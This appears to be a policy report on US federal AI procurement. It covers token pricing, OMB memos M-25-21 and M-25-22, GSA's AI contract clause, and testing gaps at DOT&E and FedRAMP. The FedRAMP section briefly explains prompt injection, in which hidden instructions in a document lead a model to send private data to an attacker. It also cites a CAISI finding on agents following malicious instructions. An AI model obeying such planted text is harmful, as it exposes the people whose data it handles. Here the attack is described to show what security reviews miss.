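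An agency can easily switch to a more expensive model by accident, because employees may simply choose the newest one from a menu. The choice of developer can affect the bill as much. Fortune put the effective price that businesses paid in September at 48 cents for OpenAI and 90 cents for Anthropic. If the OneGov discounts came off those prices, the agency would pay 24 cents for OpenAI and 54 cents for Anthropic. The comparison is rough, because customers use the two companies' models for different work, and a better model might need fewer tokens to finish a task.

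In this example, sending simple requests to cheaper models wouldn't save the most, though Suhy calls it the single largest way to cut costs. If the agency moved all its light users to a model at half the price, it would save $18,000, or about 9% of the expected bill. Moving the agent users would save more than $84,000, but their work is more likely to need the better model.

A cap of $100 per person per month would work much better in the last case in the table. It would cut the total from $547,875 to $211,875 by limiting 20 agent users, without affecting the other 180, who spend about $70 a month each. Those 20 people might be doing the agency's most valuable work, though, so a manager should be able to raise the cap for someone with a good reason.

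Personal caps don't keep total spending within budget. If all 5,000 employees spent $100 every month, the agency would owe $6 million a year. It still needs a hard cap on the order, and it would be wise to commit somewhat more than it expects to spend. With a $250,000 order, it could hold back about $45,000 for new needs. That reserve would cover light users asking twice as many questions for a year, but only about 53 more people running agents.

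## White House and GSA rules for AI contracts

An AI contract's terms determine whether the developer may train on the agency's files, whether the agency can test a new model, and how the agency gets its data back if it leaves. Two OMB memorandums of April 3, 2025 set rules that agencies must follow on these questions. M-25-21 covers using AI, and M-25-22 covers buying it. Since October 19, 2026, GSA's contracting officers have also had to include an AI clause, which binds the seller, in new contracts for products built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.

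### M-25-21 and high-impact AI

President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI at the start of his second term. As Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains, this did not undo what agencies had already done under the order. On his third day in office, Trump ordered a review of those policies, which led to the two memorandums. M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, from March 2024.

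Each agency had 60 days to name or retain a chief AI officer. The officer promotes the use of AI, oversees its risks and keeps an inventory of the agency's AI uses, which the agency must publish at least once a year. The 24 largest agencies had 180 days to publish an AI strategy, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Gourley noted in *White House Orders Federal Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* that agencies had 270 days to write policies on generative AI.

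The strictest rules apply to high-impact AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is the main basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to things such as housing, credit, jobs and critical government services. The category also covers critical infrastructure and strategic assets, including classified information.

The same product, under the same license and at the same price, can therefore be high-impact in one office and not in another. If caseworkers at the benefits agency use ChatGPT's summary to navigate a file they read in full, the use is probably not high-impact, but it almost certainly is if they decide claims from the summary alone.

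Before starting a high-impact use of AI, an agency must test the system and assess its likely impact in writing. It then has to monitor the results, train the staff who use the system, make sure a human can step in, and seek feedback from users and the public. It must also offer remedies or appeals to people affected by the decisions. Agencies had a year, until April 3, 2026, to adopt these practices, and they must stop or pause any use that falls short, as the National Law Review explains.

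A chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular use after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish it with a justification. Small pilots that the chief AI officer tracks are also exempt from the full set of practices, but giving a chatbot to a whole department would probably not qualify.

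M-24-10 had separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety. For rights-affecting AI, agencies had to look for discrimination, tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them and often let them opt out. M-25-21 merged the categories and dropped these extra duties. It kept appeals, but an appeal is less useful to people who don't know AI was involved.

### M-25-22 from planning to exit

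When the White House (2025) announced the memorandums, Greg Barbaccia blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for the government's slow adoption of AI. But M-25-22 adds quite a lot of work for buyers.

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) sets out duties for each stage of a purchase. The benefits agency would first assemble a team with expertise in fields such as purchasing, security, privacy, law and budgeting. The team would list the risks and make an initial judgment about whether staff are likely to use the tool for high-impact decisions. It would then research the market, including companies that have never sold to the government. Where practicable, it would ask for demonstrations in conditions close to those on the agency's network.

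When an agency invites offers, it must, where practicable, tell sellers if it expects a high-impact use, because they will have to supply information for the impact assessment. It should also ask for protections against lock-in, such as portable data, clear license terms and transparent prices.

In a footnote, Vought suggested favoring sellers that charge uniform public prices and don't use minimum spending requirements or exclusive discounts to steer agencies towards one company. The OpenAI and Anthropic token deals fit this advice because they have no minimum, but a $1 price that only the government can get fits it poorly. Agencies can use these criteria to compare offers but don't have to.

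Before choosing a product, the agency must test it "to the greatest extent practicable", which gives a hurried agency a lot of leeway. The contract requirements are firmer. The contract must permanently bar the seller from using the agency's nonpublic inputs, or the resulting outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. It must also address intellectual property, privacy, vendor lock-in and compliance with M-25-21.

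The agency must be able to keep testing after the award, for example every quarter. It has to test with its own data, which should resemble its real work and stay hidden from the seller, because a developer that knew the questions could tune its model to them. The seller must allow enough access and time for the tests. If the agency lets the seller run them instead, the results should be detailed enough for someone else to check.

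The rules encourage but don't require some of the most useful terms for frontier models. An agency can require that a new version meet a performance standard before release, and that the developer restore the old version if the new one fails. It should also consider asking for advance notice of new features. A developer that has retired a model for all customers may be unwilling to bring it back for one agency, so the agency would need to settle this before ordering.

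After an official authorizes the system, the agency monitors it and periodically reviews whether it is worth the money. Where practicable, the agency also decides in advance what would make it stop using the system, such as a price increase. If the agency decides not to renew the contract, it should agree with the seller on which data it will get, in what format, and when its access ends.

Vought also told GSA to publish a buying guide and build a shared online library of contract language and negotiated prices. But GAO later found that agencies weren't systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. M-25-22 doesn't require agencies to report whether they followed it. Outsiders can look up an agency's AI inventory and waivers under M-25-21, but they have no similar way to learn whether the agency tested a chatbot before buying it.

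### Start dates and exemptions

M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to options that agencies exercise after that date. Agencies had until December 29 to update their purchasing procedures, so contracting officers could have to follow the new rules for up to three months before their agency's procedures included them.

The memorandum replaced M-24-18, from fall 2024, and kept its emphasis on competition, testing and data. It added a policy of buying American-made AI wherever possible. M-24-18 also gave specific advice on generative AI and biometrics, which Vought left for later "playbooks".

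Neither memorandum covers AI that is part of a national security system (broadly, one used for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information). The exemption depends on the system, so the memoranda cover a chatbot that helps the Army's personnel office write job advertisements but not OpenAI's models on classified networks. M-25-22 also exempts the intelligence agencies entirely. It is unclear whether M-25-22 applies to the Defense Department's OTAs, even for unclassified work, because its requirements apply to contracts and an OTA is not legally a procurement contract.

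Agencies don't have to follow M-25-22 for basic research, for AI that a contractor happens to use in its work, or for common commercial products with embedded AI. For the last exemption, an agency considers whether the product is widely available to the public and has substantial uses apart from AI. A word processor that corrects grammar is exempt. ChatGPT is widely available, but AI is its whole purpose, so it is covered. An assistant like Microsoft's Copilot is harder to classify, though Vought wrote that word processing software used mainly for its AI would probably be covered.

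### The rule on "unbiased AI"

In July 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which lets agencies buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles". Under the first, truth-seeking, models should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, ideological neutrality, they should be nonpartisan and not favor "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into answers unless users ask for those judgments or can readily see them.

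OMB carried out the order through memo M-26-04 in December 2025. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures, and they must make compliance with the principles a condition of new LLM contracts. They must also obtain basic documents from the seller, including its acceptable use policy, a description of the model and guidance for users. Users must have a way to report bad answers. OMB advised agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers.

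Truthfulness is easier to enforce than neutrality. An agency can ask a model when Congress passed a law and check the date. To test neutrality, it might ask matched questions about two parties' tax plans and compare the answers, but these may differ because one plan has stronger evidence behind it. The testers would first have to agree on what counts as a neutral answer, and a new administration might disagree with them.

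### GSA's first draft

GSA published a draft AI clause on March 6, 2026, a week after the president told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) pointed out that GSA used the comment process for updating schedule contracts, without formal rulemaking. GSA gave companies two weeks to respond, then extended the deadline by two weeks.

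GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government a license to use AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the AI from refusing requests because of the seller's or developer's "discretionary policies". GSA said this did not require retraining the model, but developers train many refusals into their models, so it is unclear how a seller could have complied. Anthropic had just refused, in a dispute over one agreement, to drop its limits on military use. The draft would have made accepting any lawful government use a condition of selling through GSA for companies like it.

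The draft would also have banned all foreign AI, including components made or controlled by non-American companies, and made contractors responsible for their AI suppliers. Carahsoft, which trains none of the models it sells, would have been responsible for OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic.

The clause could also have applied to companies that merely used AI in their own work, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026). For example, a consulting firm might have had to disclose a chatbot it used to help write a report.

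Other parts of the draft were similar to provisions in M-25-22. The seller had to let agencies export their chat histories, uploaded files and custom knowledge bases in formats other systems could read. It also had to use reasonable efforts to offer access to a successor model for 30 days before withdrawing the old one, or 15 days for a minor version. During that time, the benefits agency could look for mistakes that only the new model made.

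### The revision and the objections to it

On June 17 GSA published a rewritten draft in the Federal Register and asked for comments by August 3. It wanted the comments before deciding on a deviation or a formal rule, according to its notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026).

GSA had dropped the license for any lawful purpose, narrowed the clause to LLMs and given contractors more protection. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), contractors would keep their existing intellectual property and get written notice and a chance to fix a problem before GSA ended a contract for cause.

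Companies still objected to how far the duties reached. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explained that contractors had to pass them through the whole supply chain, including to developers who might have no part in the main contract. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. For example, a small company that builds a search tool on Meta's Llama has no negotiated contract with Meta that could include GSA's terms, and Meta never sees the agency's data.

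That was probably the industry's best argument. Nvidia made a similar one, saying that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". BSA, a software industry group, wanted to limit the clause to LLM developers and exempt more commercial products. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the clause.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement complained in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the draft departed from commercial practice. This was awkward for GSA because the president had ordered agencies to favor commercial products, and the FAR has long discouraged unusual terms in commercial contracts. But a developer's standard terms don't give an agency everything M-25-22 requires, so GSA had to depart from commercial practice to some extent.

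Civil-society groups were more concerned about politics. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn wrote a joint letter objecting to the "unbiased AI principles".

### The final clause

GSA issued the final text as a deviation on September 28, 2026. It lasts until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a formal rule, for which GSA has given no date. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and may add it to existing contracts.

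GSA's clause covers chatbots, software agents and office tools in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data. It no longer covers AI that a contractor uses only internally, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA did not grant the wider exemption for commercial products that BSA wanted. An office suite with a built-in assistant might be exempt from M-25-22 as a common commercial product but still come under GSA's clause.

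| Subject | March 2026 draft | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Use of data | The government owns what staff enter and what the AI produces; sellers may not use either to train models or guide sales | The June draft kept the training ban; the final clause gives hosting, support and security companies access only as far as the work requires |
| License | Any lawful government purpose, with no refusals based on company policy | GSA dropped the license for any lawful purpose in June |
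| Portability | Open formats and export of all government data | The June draft apparently kept a portability requirement |
| Testing | The government can run automated tests at any time and keep its questions secret | The final clause keeps the right to run automated tests |
| Suspension | Until the seller fixes performance problems | At any time, with no such limit |
| Foreign AI | Prohibited, including components | Screening based on risk from June; in the final clause, contractors need not pass foreign-control terms to fully open models or open-source components |
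| Upstream suppliers | The contractor answers for the company that supplies the AI | The contractor must make its best efforts to vet subcontractors, and passes duties only to those that handle government data |
| Cost of removing the AI | The contractor pays reasonable costs if GSA ends the contract over the unbiased AI principles | After termination for cause, at most 25% of the affected order |

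The exception for fully open models is narrow. For a model to qualify, its developer has to publish the architecture, weights, code and training data, and most companies that release weights don't release the data. A contractor that builds on a foreign open-weight model therefore still has to deal with the foreign-control terms, even if it runs the model entirely on its own computers in the United States.

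A new definition, "government usage context," covers records that exist because the government used the AI and that reveal, alone or together, how the government works or what it is doing. If an office that handles sanctions suddenly asks thousands of questions about one country's banks, the pattern could reveal its plans even if no single question is secret. Tillipman, who had proposed a similar definition at a GSA listening session in July, was "obviously thrilled" with the new one.

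The definition could also affect whether vendors may use an agency's usage records to set renewal prices. The March draft prohibited using government data to guide sales or strategy, but exempted technical records such as token counts unless they contained usage context. Because the final definition mentions the government's "workloads", an agency could argue that detailed records of its token use are protected too. GSA should settle this before the next round of offers.

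### How much of the neutrality rule remains

GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" from the final clause. A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make its model prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and must have it acknowledge uncertainty. Tillipman responded "Hallelujah", Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’*. Tillipman thought the changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually".

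GSA could not repeal the executive order, and some of the old language remains. Contractors must still provide documents on their testing for the principles when asked, and the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supported testing for bias but didn't know what that phrase meant, and worried that officials could apply it to any content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thought an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor", but considered the final version much less open to political abuse than the earlier ones.

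The right to suspend an LLM at any time makes this concern more serious. This right matters little when an agency orders tokens, because the agency can stop using them anyway. It matters more to a company that has sold seats for a year or depends on one large federal customer. A published definition of ideological content, with sample questions, would make the testing much fairer to sellers.

### The rules applied to a one-dollar order

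M-25-22 has no minimum price, so a low price doesn't exempt a purchase. But it applies to contracts that follow a solicitation, and an agency can place a one-dollar schedule order without one. Carahsoft's underlying contract dates from 2018 and the first ChatGPT orders from August 2025, both before the memorandum's start date. A literal reader could conclude that M-25-22 didn't cover many of the one-dollar orders. That would be strange for purchases that gave AI to whole departments, and a cautious agency would follow the memorandum anyway. M-25-21 applies to high-impact uses however the agency bought the product.

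GSA's clause may also be missing from an order. GSA signed OpenAI's second deal more than a month before the clause became mandatory. It planned to add the clause to the schedule on November 6 through Refresh 34, an update of the standard terms, but it has to modify each existing contract for the update to apply. An agency should check that the contract it is ordering from includes the clause.

| Duty | Who has to do it | Why a dollar price makes it easy to miss |
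|---|---|---|
| Put GSA's AI clause in the schedule contract | GSA | The agency may assume that every current offer includes it |
| Settle prices and data terms for all agencies | GSA, with the agency adding anything special it needs | Few lawyers will spend a week negotiating a one-dollar order |
| Decide whether a use is high-impact | Ordering agency | There may be no written requirement to review, and uses change after the purchase |
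| Test the product on the agency's own work | Ordering agency | The test costs far more than the license |
| Authorize the system and protect personal data | Ordering agency, which can reuse FedRAMP's security review | Staff may treat GSA's listing as an approval |
| Monitor results and offer appeals for high-impact uses | Ordering agency | The price pays for none of this work |
| Plan the exit | Ordering agency, using its export rights | Nobody expects to need a plan for something nearly free |

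GSA is well placed to do the work that is the same for every agency. It can negotiate one ban on training and one export format, and its USAi tests can help an agency narrow its choice of models. But it can't tell whether a caseworker in a regional office has stopped reading the files. The agency remains responsible for checking that, and of these tasks it is the most likely to affect someone's benefits.

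A practical safeguard would be to base reviews on the number of users and the kind of work, regardless of price. For example, an agency could require a short review before any AI tool reaches more than 500 employees or handles a benefits file. This might delay a popular product by a few weeks, but the agency would identify most of the duties in the table before staff came to rely on the tool.

The cap on removal costs also works badly for one-dollar orders. If GSA or an agency ends a $1 million order for tokens for cause, the contractor could owe up to $250,000 towards removing the AI. On a one-dollar order covering a whole department, it could owe at most 25 cents.

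## Testing and security review on the fast routes

OMB's rules leave most testing of AI to the agency that wants to use it. For major weapons, Congress gave part of the testing to an official with no stake in the purchase, the Defense Department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). It created the post in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Army's Sergeant York antiaircraft gun did badly in tests, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). DOT&E's legal powers cover large weapons programs but not most purchases of frontier AI.

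### From the test range to full production

A new weapon first goes through developmental testing, in which engineers check whether it meets its specifications, such as how far a missile flies. It later goes through operational testing, which the U.S. Code defines as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether a weapon is effective and suitable for "typical military users". Operational testing can reveal problems that developmental testing misses, such as a missile that meets every specification but that tired soldiers can't reload in the dark.

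Section 4171 of title 10, *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, sets the rules for operational testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) must approve the test plan and its funding in writing before operational testing of a major program starts. The manufacturer's employees can't help conduct the tests unless they would also support the weapon in combat, and a computer simulation alone doesn't count as a test. The director then reports to the defense secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon proved effective and suitable. The department can't move beyond low-rate initial production, the first small batches, until the defense committees have that report. Section 4172 sets a similar condition for tests of how well major systems survive attack.

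The report doesn't have to be favorable. DOT&E has no veto, so its influence comes from giving Congress an independent account before the department has spent most of the money.

These accounts are often unflattering. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated 4 of 11 systems operationally effective and 3 of 13 suitable, a rating that covers reliability, safety and training. Over the previous nine years, the shares were 53% and 48%. DOT&E rated too few systems in 2025 to show that weapons are getting worse, but many still have serious problems when independent testers see them. In 10 of its 28 evaluations, DOT&E couldn't reach a full judgment because early testing and early fielding hadn't produced enough data.

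### Why AI purchases rarely trigger the law

Section 4171 applies to major defense acquisition programs. A program counts as major if its expected cost passes a high threshold or if DOT&E's director designates it. When deciding what to oversee, DOT&E also considers how interested Congress is and whether a system provides a critical warfighting capability. The director could therefore oversee even a cheap AI tool that recommends targets. DOT&E already oversees some ordinary software, including the Army's pay system and the military's electronic health records.

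Suppose the Army orders 50,000 chatbot seats for office work. The company has already developed the product, so the Army has no development program to test. Licenses have no initial production run, so the purchase never reaches the point at which the law would stop it. The order would probably cost too little to count as major, and office work is not combat. Unless the director designates the chatbot, the Army can start using it without a DOT&E test.

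A prototype OTA also comes before any production decision, but using an OTA doesn't exempt a program from DOT&E oversight. DOT&E's annual report has an entry on the augmented-reality headsets that the Army bought from Microsoft under an OTA. A frontier AI production agreement of that size might well attract oversight too, but the department's four frontier AI prototype agreements are far smaller and much less likely to do so.

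The software acquisition pathway removes the trigger more directly. Congress created it in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 so that programs could deliver usable software within about a year of first receiving money, then update it at least annually. Under the act, software on the pathway doesn't count as a major program, whatever it costs, unless a senior acquisition official decides that it should. Programs still have to test their software, but DOT&E needs to approve the test plans only for programs it has put on its oversight list.

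In December 2025 GAO compared the department's testing policies with good practices in product development, which include involving testers early, testing repeatedly and asking users for feedback. The policies for the software pathway reflected more of these practices than the policies for most weapons did. A program may therefore test more often on the pathway than off it, but with less independent scrutiny.

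Some evidence suggests that programs use fast routes to avoid tests, though it comes from weapons programs. DOT&E staff told GAO they feared that the military services could use the "middle tier" pathway, a fast route for prototypes and early fielding, to avoid tests. DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

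### The May 2025 cuts

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, with at most one senior executive. He wrote in the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He gave the department seven days to end contractor support, though DOT&E could ask for some of it back after 60 days. He estimated that the reorganization would save more than $300 million a year.

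Counts of the earlier staff differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 82 civilians and 12 military members. GAO later counted 126 authorized civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The cut to 30 was therefore between 63% and 76%, depending on the starting figure.

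The savings are hard to explain by staff cuts alone. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* put the number of contract staff at 100 to 200. If Hegseth eliminated 200 of them and 96 civilian positions, a $300 million saving would be just over $1 million per person. Either much of the money came from other testing work or the estimate was too high. In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross were still asking for the analysis behind the estimate.

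Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the order "reckless and damaging". The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that the cost of fielding faulty weapons would eventually far exceed the savings. Warren and Norcross called the cuts "dangerous" in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). The department hadn't shown Congress which of the office's work went beyond what the law requires, though a testing office can accumulate such work.

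DOT&E has since regained some positions. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 45 authorized civilian positions as of January 2026. The cyber assessment team, which had fallen from ten positions to five, was back to nine. The land warfare team had fallen from 19 to four and regained only one. The number of programs under oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, but some of the programs removed had finished testing, merged or been canceled, so the drop overstates the loss of oversight.

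The remaining staff told GAO they had to cover more programs, sometimes in fields they didn't know well. GAO concluded that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it didn't identify a case of this happening.

There is also no public example of an AI program that skipped a test because of the cuts, and DOT&E was probably overseeing few purchases of frontier models anyway. The cuts matter more for the testing the office might have taken on later. The reorganization eliminated its emerging technologies directorate just before the department began buying frontier models in earnest. DOT&E's annual report calls for investment in people who understand AI, but the office is unlikely to take on chatbot testing voluntarily when it already struggles to cover existing weapons.

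### Speed becomes a buying criterion

In January 2026 Hegseth went further in an AI strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Defense Department. He wanted AI vendors' latest models in use within 30 days of public release and made this a "primary procurement criterion", according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The memo lists testing, certification and security authorization among possible "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement. Hegseth said such barriers "are now treated as operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

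The board can't waive section 4171, because Congress wrote it. But frontier AI rarely falls under that section, so most of the tests it would face come from department policy, which the board can waive. The law would still require testing for a missile, but it may not require any for a model that helps officers decide where to fire it.

President Trump reinforced the 30-day goal in a national security memorandum on June 5. The memorandum also calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but it doesn't name an office to ensure this or fund the work (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). A month earlier, the department had increased the number of frontier AI vendors approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. Its office for overseeing responsible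 use of AI had filled three of ten positions by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

Kane and Chaudhry supported removing many of the old barriers. But they argued that hurried evaluation can slow adoption, because troops who don't know when a model fails will learn not to trust it. They also noted that the department missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. Testing was evidently not the only thing delaying those projects.

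Congress has mostly tried to protect DOT&E's existing work. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. Appropriators also gave DOT&E 60 days to report on how the reorganization had affected testing, but it hadn't sent the report by May 2026.

On July 30, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The department called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". The watchdog group POGO found that many of the files were still online for anyone who knew the addresses, and republished them. According to POGO, the removal appeared to break federal law, which requires an unclassified annual report and public posting of reports to Congress. Warren and Norcross demanded that the department restore the links (Terrill, 2026,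 *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

The defense authorization bills for fiscal year 2027 could change DOT&E again. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 on July 22, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The House bill has a section on DOT&E's deputy directors, whose rank the reorganization lowered, according to Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation. The Senate bill has a section on an alternative testing pathway for certain programs. Judging by their titles, neither section is about commercial AI.

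### What FedRAMP checks

Civilian agencies have never had an equivalent of DOT&E. The main government-wide review of a chatbot is FedRAMP, which covers security. A company documents how its service controls access, encrypts data, records activity and responds to break-ins. An outside assessor tests these controls, which number more than 300 for a service handling moderately sensitive data. FedRAMP reviews the results, and each agency then decides whether to authorize the service for its own use. The company has to keep reporting on security afterwards.

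FedRAMP doesn't test whether a model's answers are right, how often it makes up a source, or whether it is politically biased. A chatbot that keeps a disability file secure but gets the date of the claimant's injury wrong can still meet every FedRAMP requirement. When a developer puts a new model into an authorized service, FedRAMP generally treats it as a change to that service, so the company doesn't have to start the process again.

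Some risks, such as prompt injection, involve both security and model behavior. An attacker puts hidden instructions in a document, and when an employee asks the model for a summary, it follows those instructions and might send the attacker private data. An assessor who checks passwords, encryption and networks could easily miss this weakness, because it lies in how the model responds to text.

GSA announced a faster route, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. Under the traditional process, a company had to write hundreds of pages of documentation and often waited a year or more. The new route doesn't require an agency sponsor and uses automated evidence where possible, such as a daily check that stored data is encrypted. In August 2025, the month of the first $1 offers, GSA gave priority to AI chat services designed for routine use by federal employees.

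For software that changes every week, an automated daily check can be better than a long document that soon goes out of date. But it works best for questions with a clear yes or no answer. Judging whether a company's engineers would notice a skilled intruder is much harder to automate, and someone at FedRAMP still has to decide whether the evidence proves what the company claims.

FedRAMP has fewer people to do that than it used to. It says it operates "with an absolute minimum of support staff", and former employees told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that the program had "strengthened oversight and accountability mechanisms".

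The cloud companies also choose and pay their own assessors. ProPublica found that FedRAMP authorized a Microsoft cloud service after a five-year review, despite serious doubts about its security, partly because the program lacked the resources to continue. A former reviewer said two assessors had recommended the service even though they couldn't fully vet it. One of the firms denied this. FedRAMP had set up a "back channel" for assessors to raise concerns they might leave out of official reports for fear of angering clients.

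GSA said that having companies pay their own auditors creates no inherent conflict of interest if the auditors meet professional standards. Public companies also pay their financial auditors, but a regulator inspects those auditors' work. FedRAMP has less capacity for such inspections now that it is smaller.

### Who else tests the models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers, sometimes before release. It focuses on national security risks, such as whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. It also compares foreign models with American ones. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents running on one DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running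 on American models. This result helps a buyer worried about prompt injection, but it doesn't show which model best summarizes a disability file. CAISI can't stop an agency from buying a model.

According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), in July 2026 NIST announced a broader program, the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

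Developers publish their own evaluations with most major releases. They know their models best and can run tests that no agency could afford, but they also choose which tests to run and which results to publish. The seller's results may be the most detailed ones an agency has when it buys a chatbot. By contrast, section 4171 bars a contractor that helped develop a major weapon from setting the criteria for the weapon's operational evaluation.

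GSA's USAi platform can supply a common set of tests as a starting point, but a pilot comes closest to operational testing because an agency's own employees use the model for their own work. Pilots often attract volunteers who already like AI, though, and an agency that only asks whether they enjoyed the tool will learn little about its mistakes. A better pilot would have some caseworkers summarize files with AI and others summarize the same files without it, then have reviewers compare the summaries without knowing which ones used AI.

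Agencies also need contract rights to test properly. In *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*, Tillipman (2026) argued that the government buys AI through commercial routes that weren't designed for it and fails to secure adequate transparency, audit rights and safeguards. In Tillipman's view, the dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use had distracted people from this more consequential failure.

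### Testing a model that keeps changing

DOT&E's traditional method would suit frontier AI badly even if the office had plenty of staff, because developers replace their models so often. Kane and Chaudhry call this method "test now, deploy forever". Shorter tests of every version, followed by regular checks during use, would give less certainty about any one version but more information about the one employees are using.

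In 2025, GAO recommended that the Defense Department require repeated testing and continuing feedback from users. GAO said the department fully agreed with seven of its 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five. The department's operational test office, DOT&E, plans to use data from early operations and to work with companies on building diagnostics into software.

Repeated testing can also catch errors that a single test would probably miss. In the earlier example, 2,000 employees of a benefits agency each summarized ten files a day, 20,000 in total. Suppose the model leaves out a decisive fact in one of every 1,000 summaries. A test on 300 files would have a 74% chance of finding no such error, yet the agency would produce about 20 such summaries every day. If reviewers checked a random 1% of each day's summaries, they would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one within 20 working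 days, assuming they recognized it.

Checking 200 summaries a day at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours, the work of six or seven full-time employees. At $60 an hour, the review would cost $750,000 a year, compared with $450,000 for the tokens. The agency could check fewer summaries, but it would take longer to notice a problem.

Comparing versions of a model is also difficult. Suppose the old model makes mistakes in 10 of 500 test files and the new one in 20. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 15 even if the two were equally good, so the agency would need more files before drawing a firm conclusion. It should test both models on the same files, which requires advance notice of each change and access to both versions for long enough to compare them. The testers should not report to the manager who championed the tool, and someone needs the authority to turn it off.

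The main objection to testing in use is that early mistakes harm real people. That risk may be acceptable when a caseworker reads the whole file alongside the summary, but not when a tool recommends targets, because the first serious error could kill someone. A targeting tool needs a demanding test before anyone relies on it and repeated tests afterwards. The department's 30-day goal could be compatible with this if testers already had realistic exercises to run on each new model, but 30 days is far too short to design them from scratch.

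## Favoritism and conflicts of interest in awards

Federal officials must choose suppliers impartially and stay out of decisions that affect their own finances. Critics say the government favored xAI because of Elon Musk, offered Anthropic a contract that rivals should have been able to compete for, and had earlier excluded Anthropic for criticizing the government. Only the last accusation has reached a court. In August 2026 a judge found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic, but a month later an appeals court upheld a separate exclusion of the company. The suspicions about xAI rest mostly on timing and one leaked email.

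### The rules on impartiality

The FAR has long required officials to do business "with complete impartiality and with preferential treatment for none". The executive branch's ethics rules impose a similar duty, which also applies to officials who sign OTAs.

An agency that wants to buy from one company without competition usually has to show that only that company can meet its need. It can't use its own lack of planning as the reason for skipping competition. The contracting officer must write a justification that describes the market research, lists other companies that expressed interest, and explains why the price will be fair and how the agency will remove barriers to competition next time. Larger awards need approval from more senior officials. The agency normally has to publish the justification within 14 days of the award.

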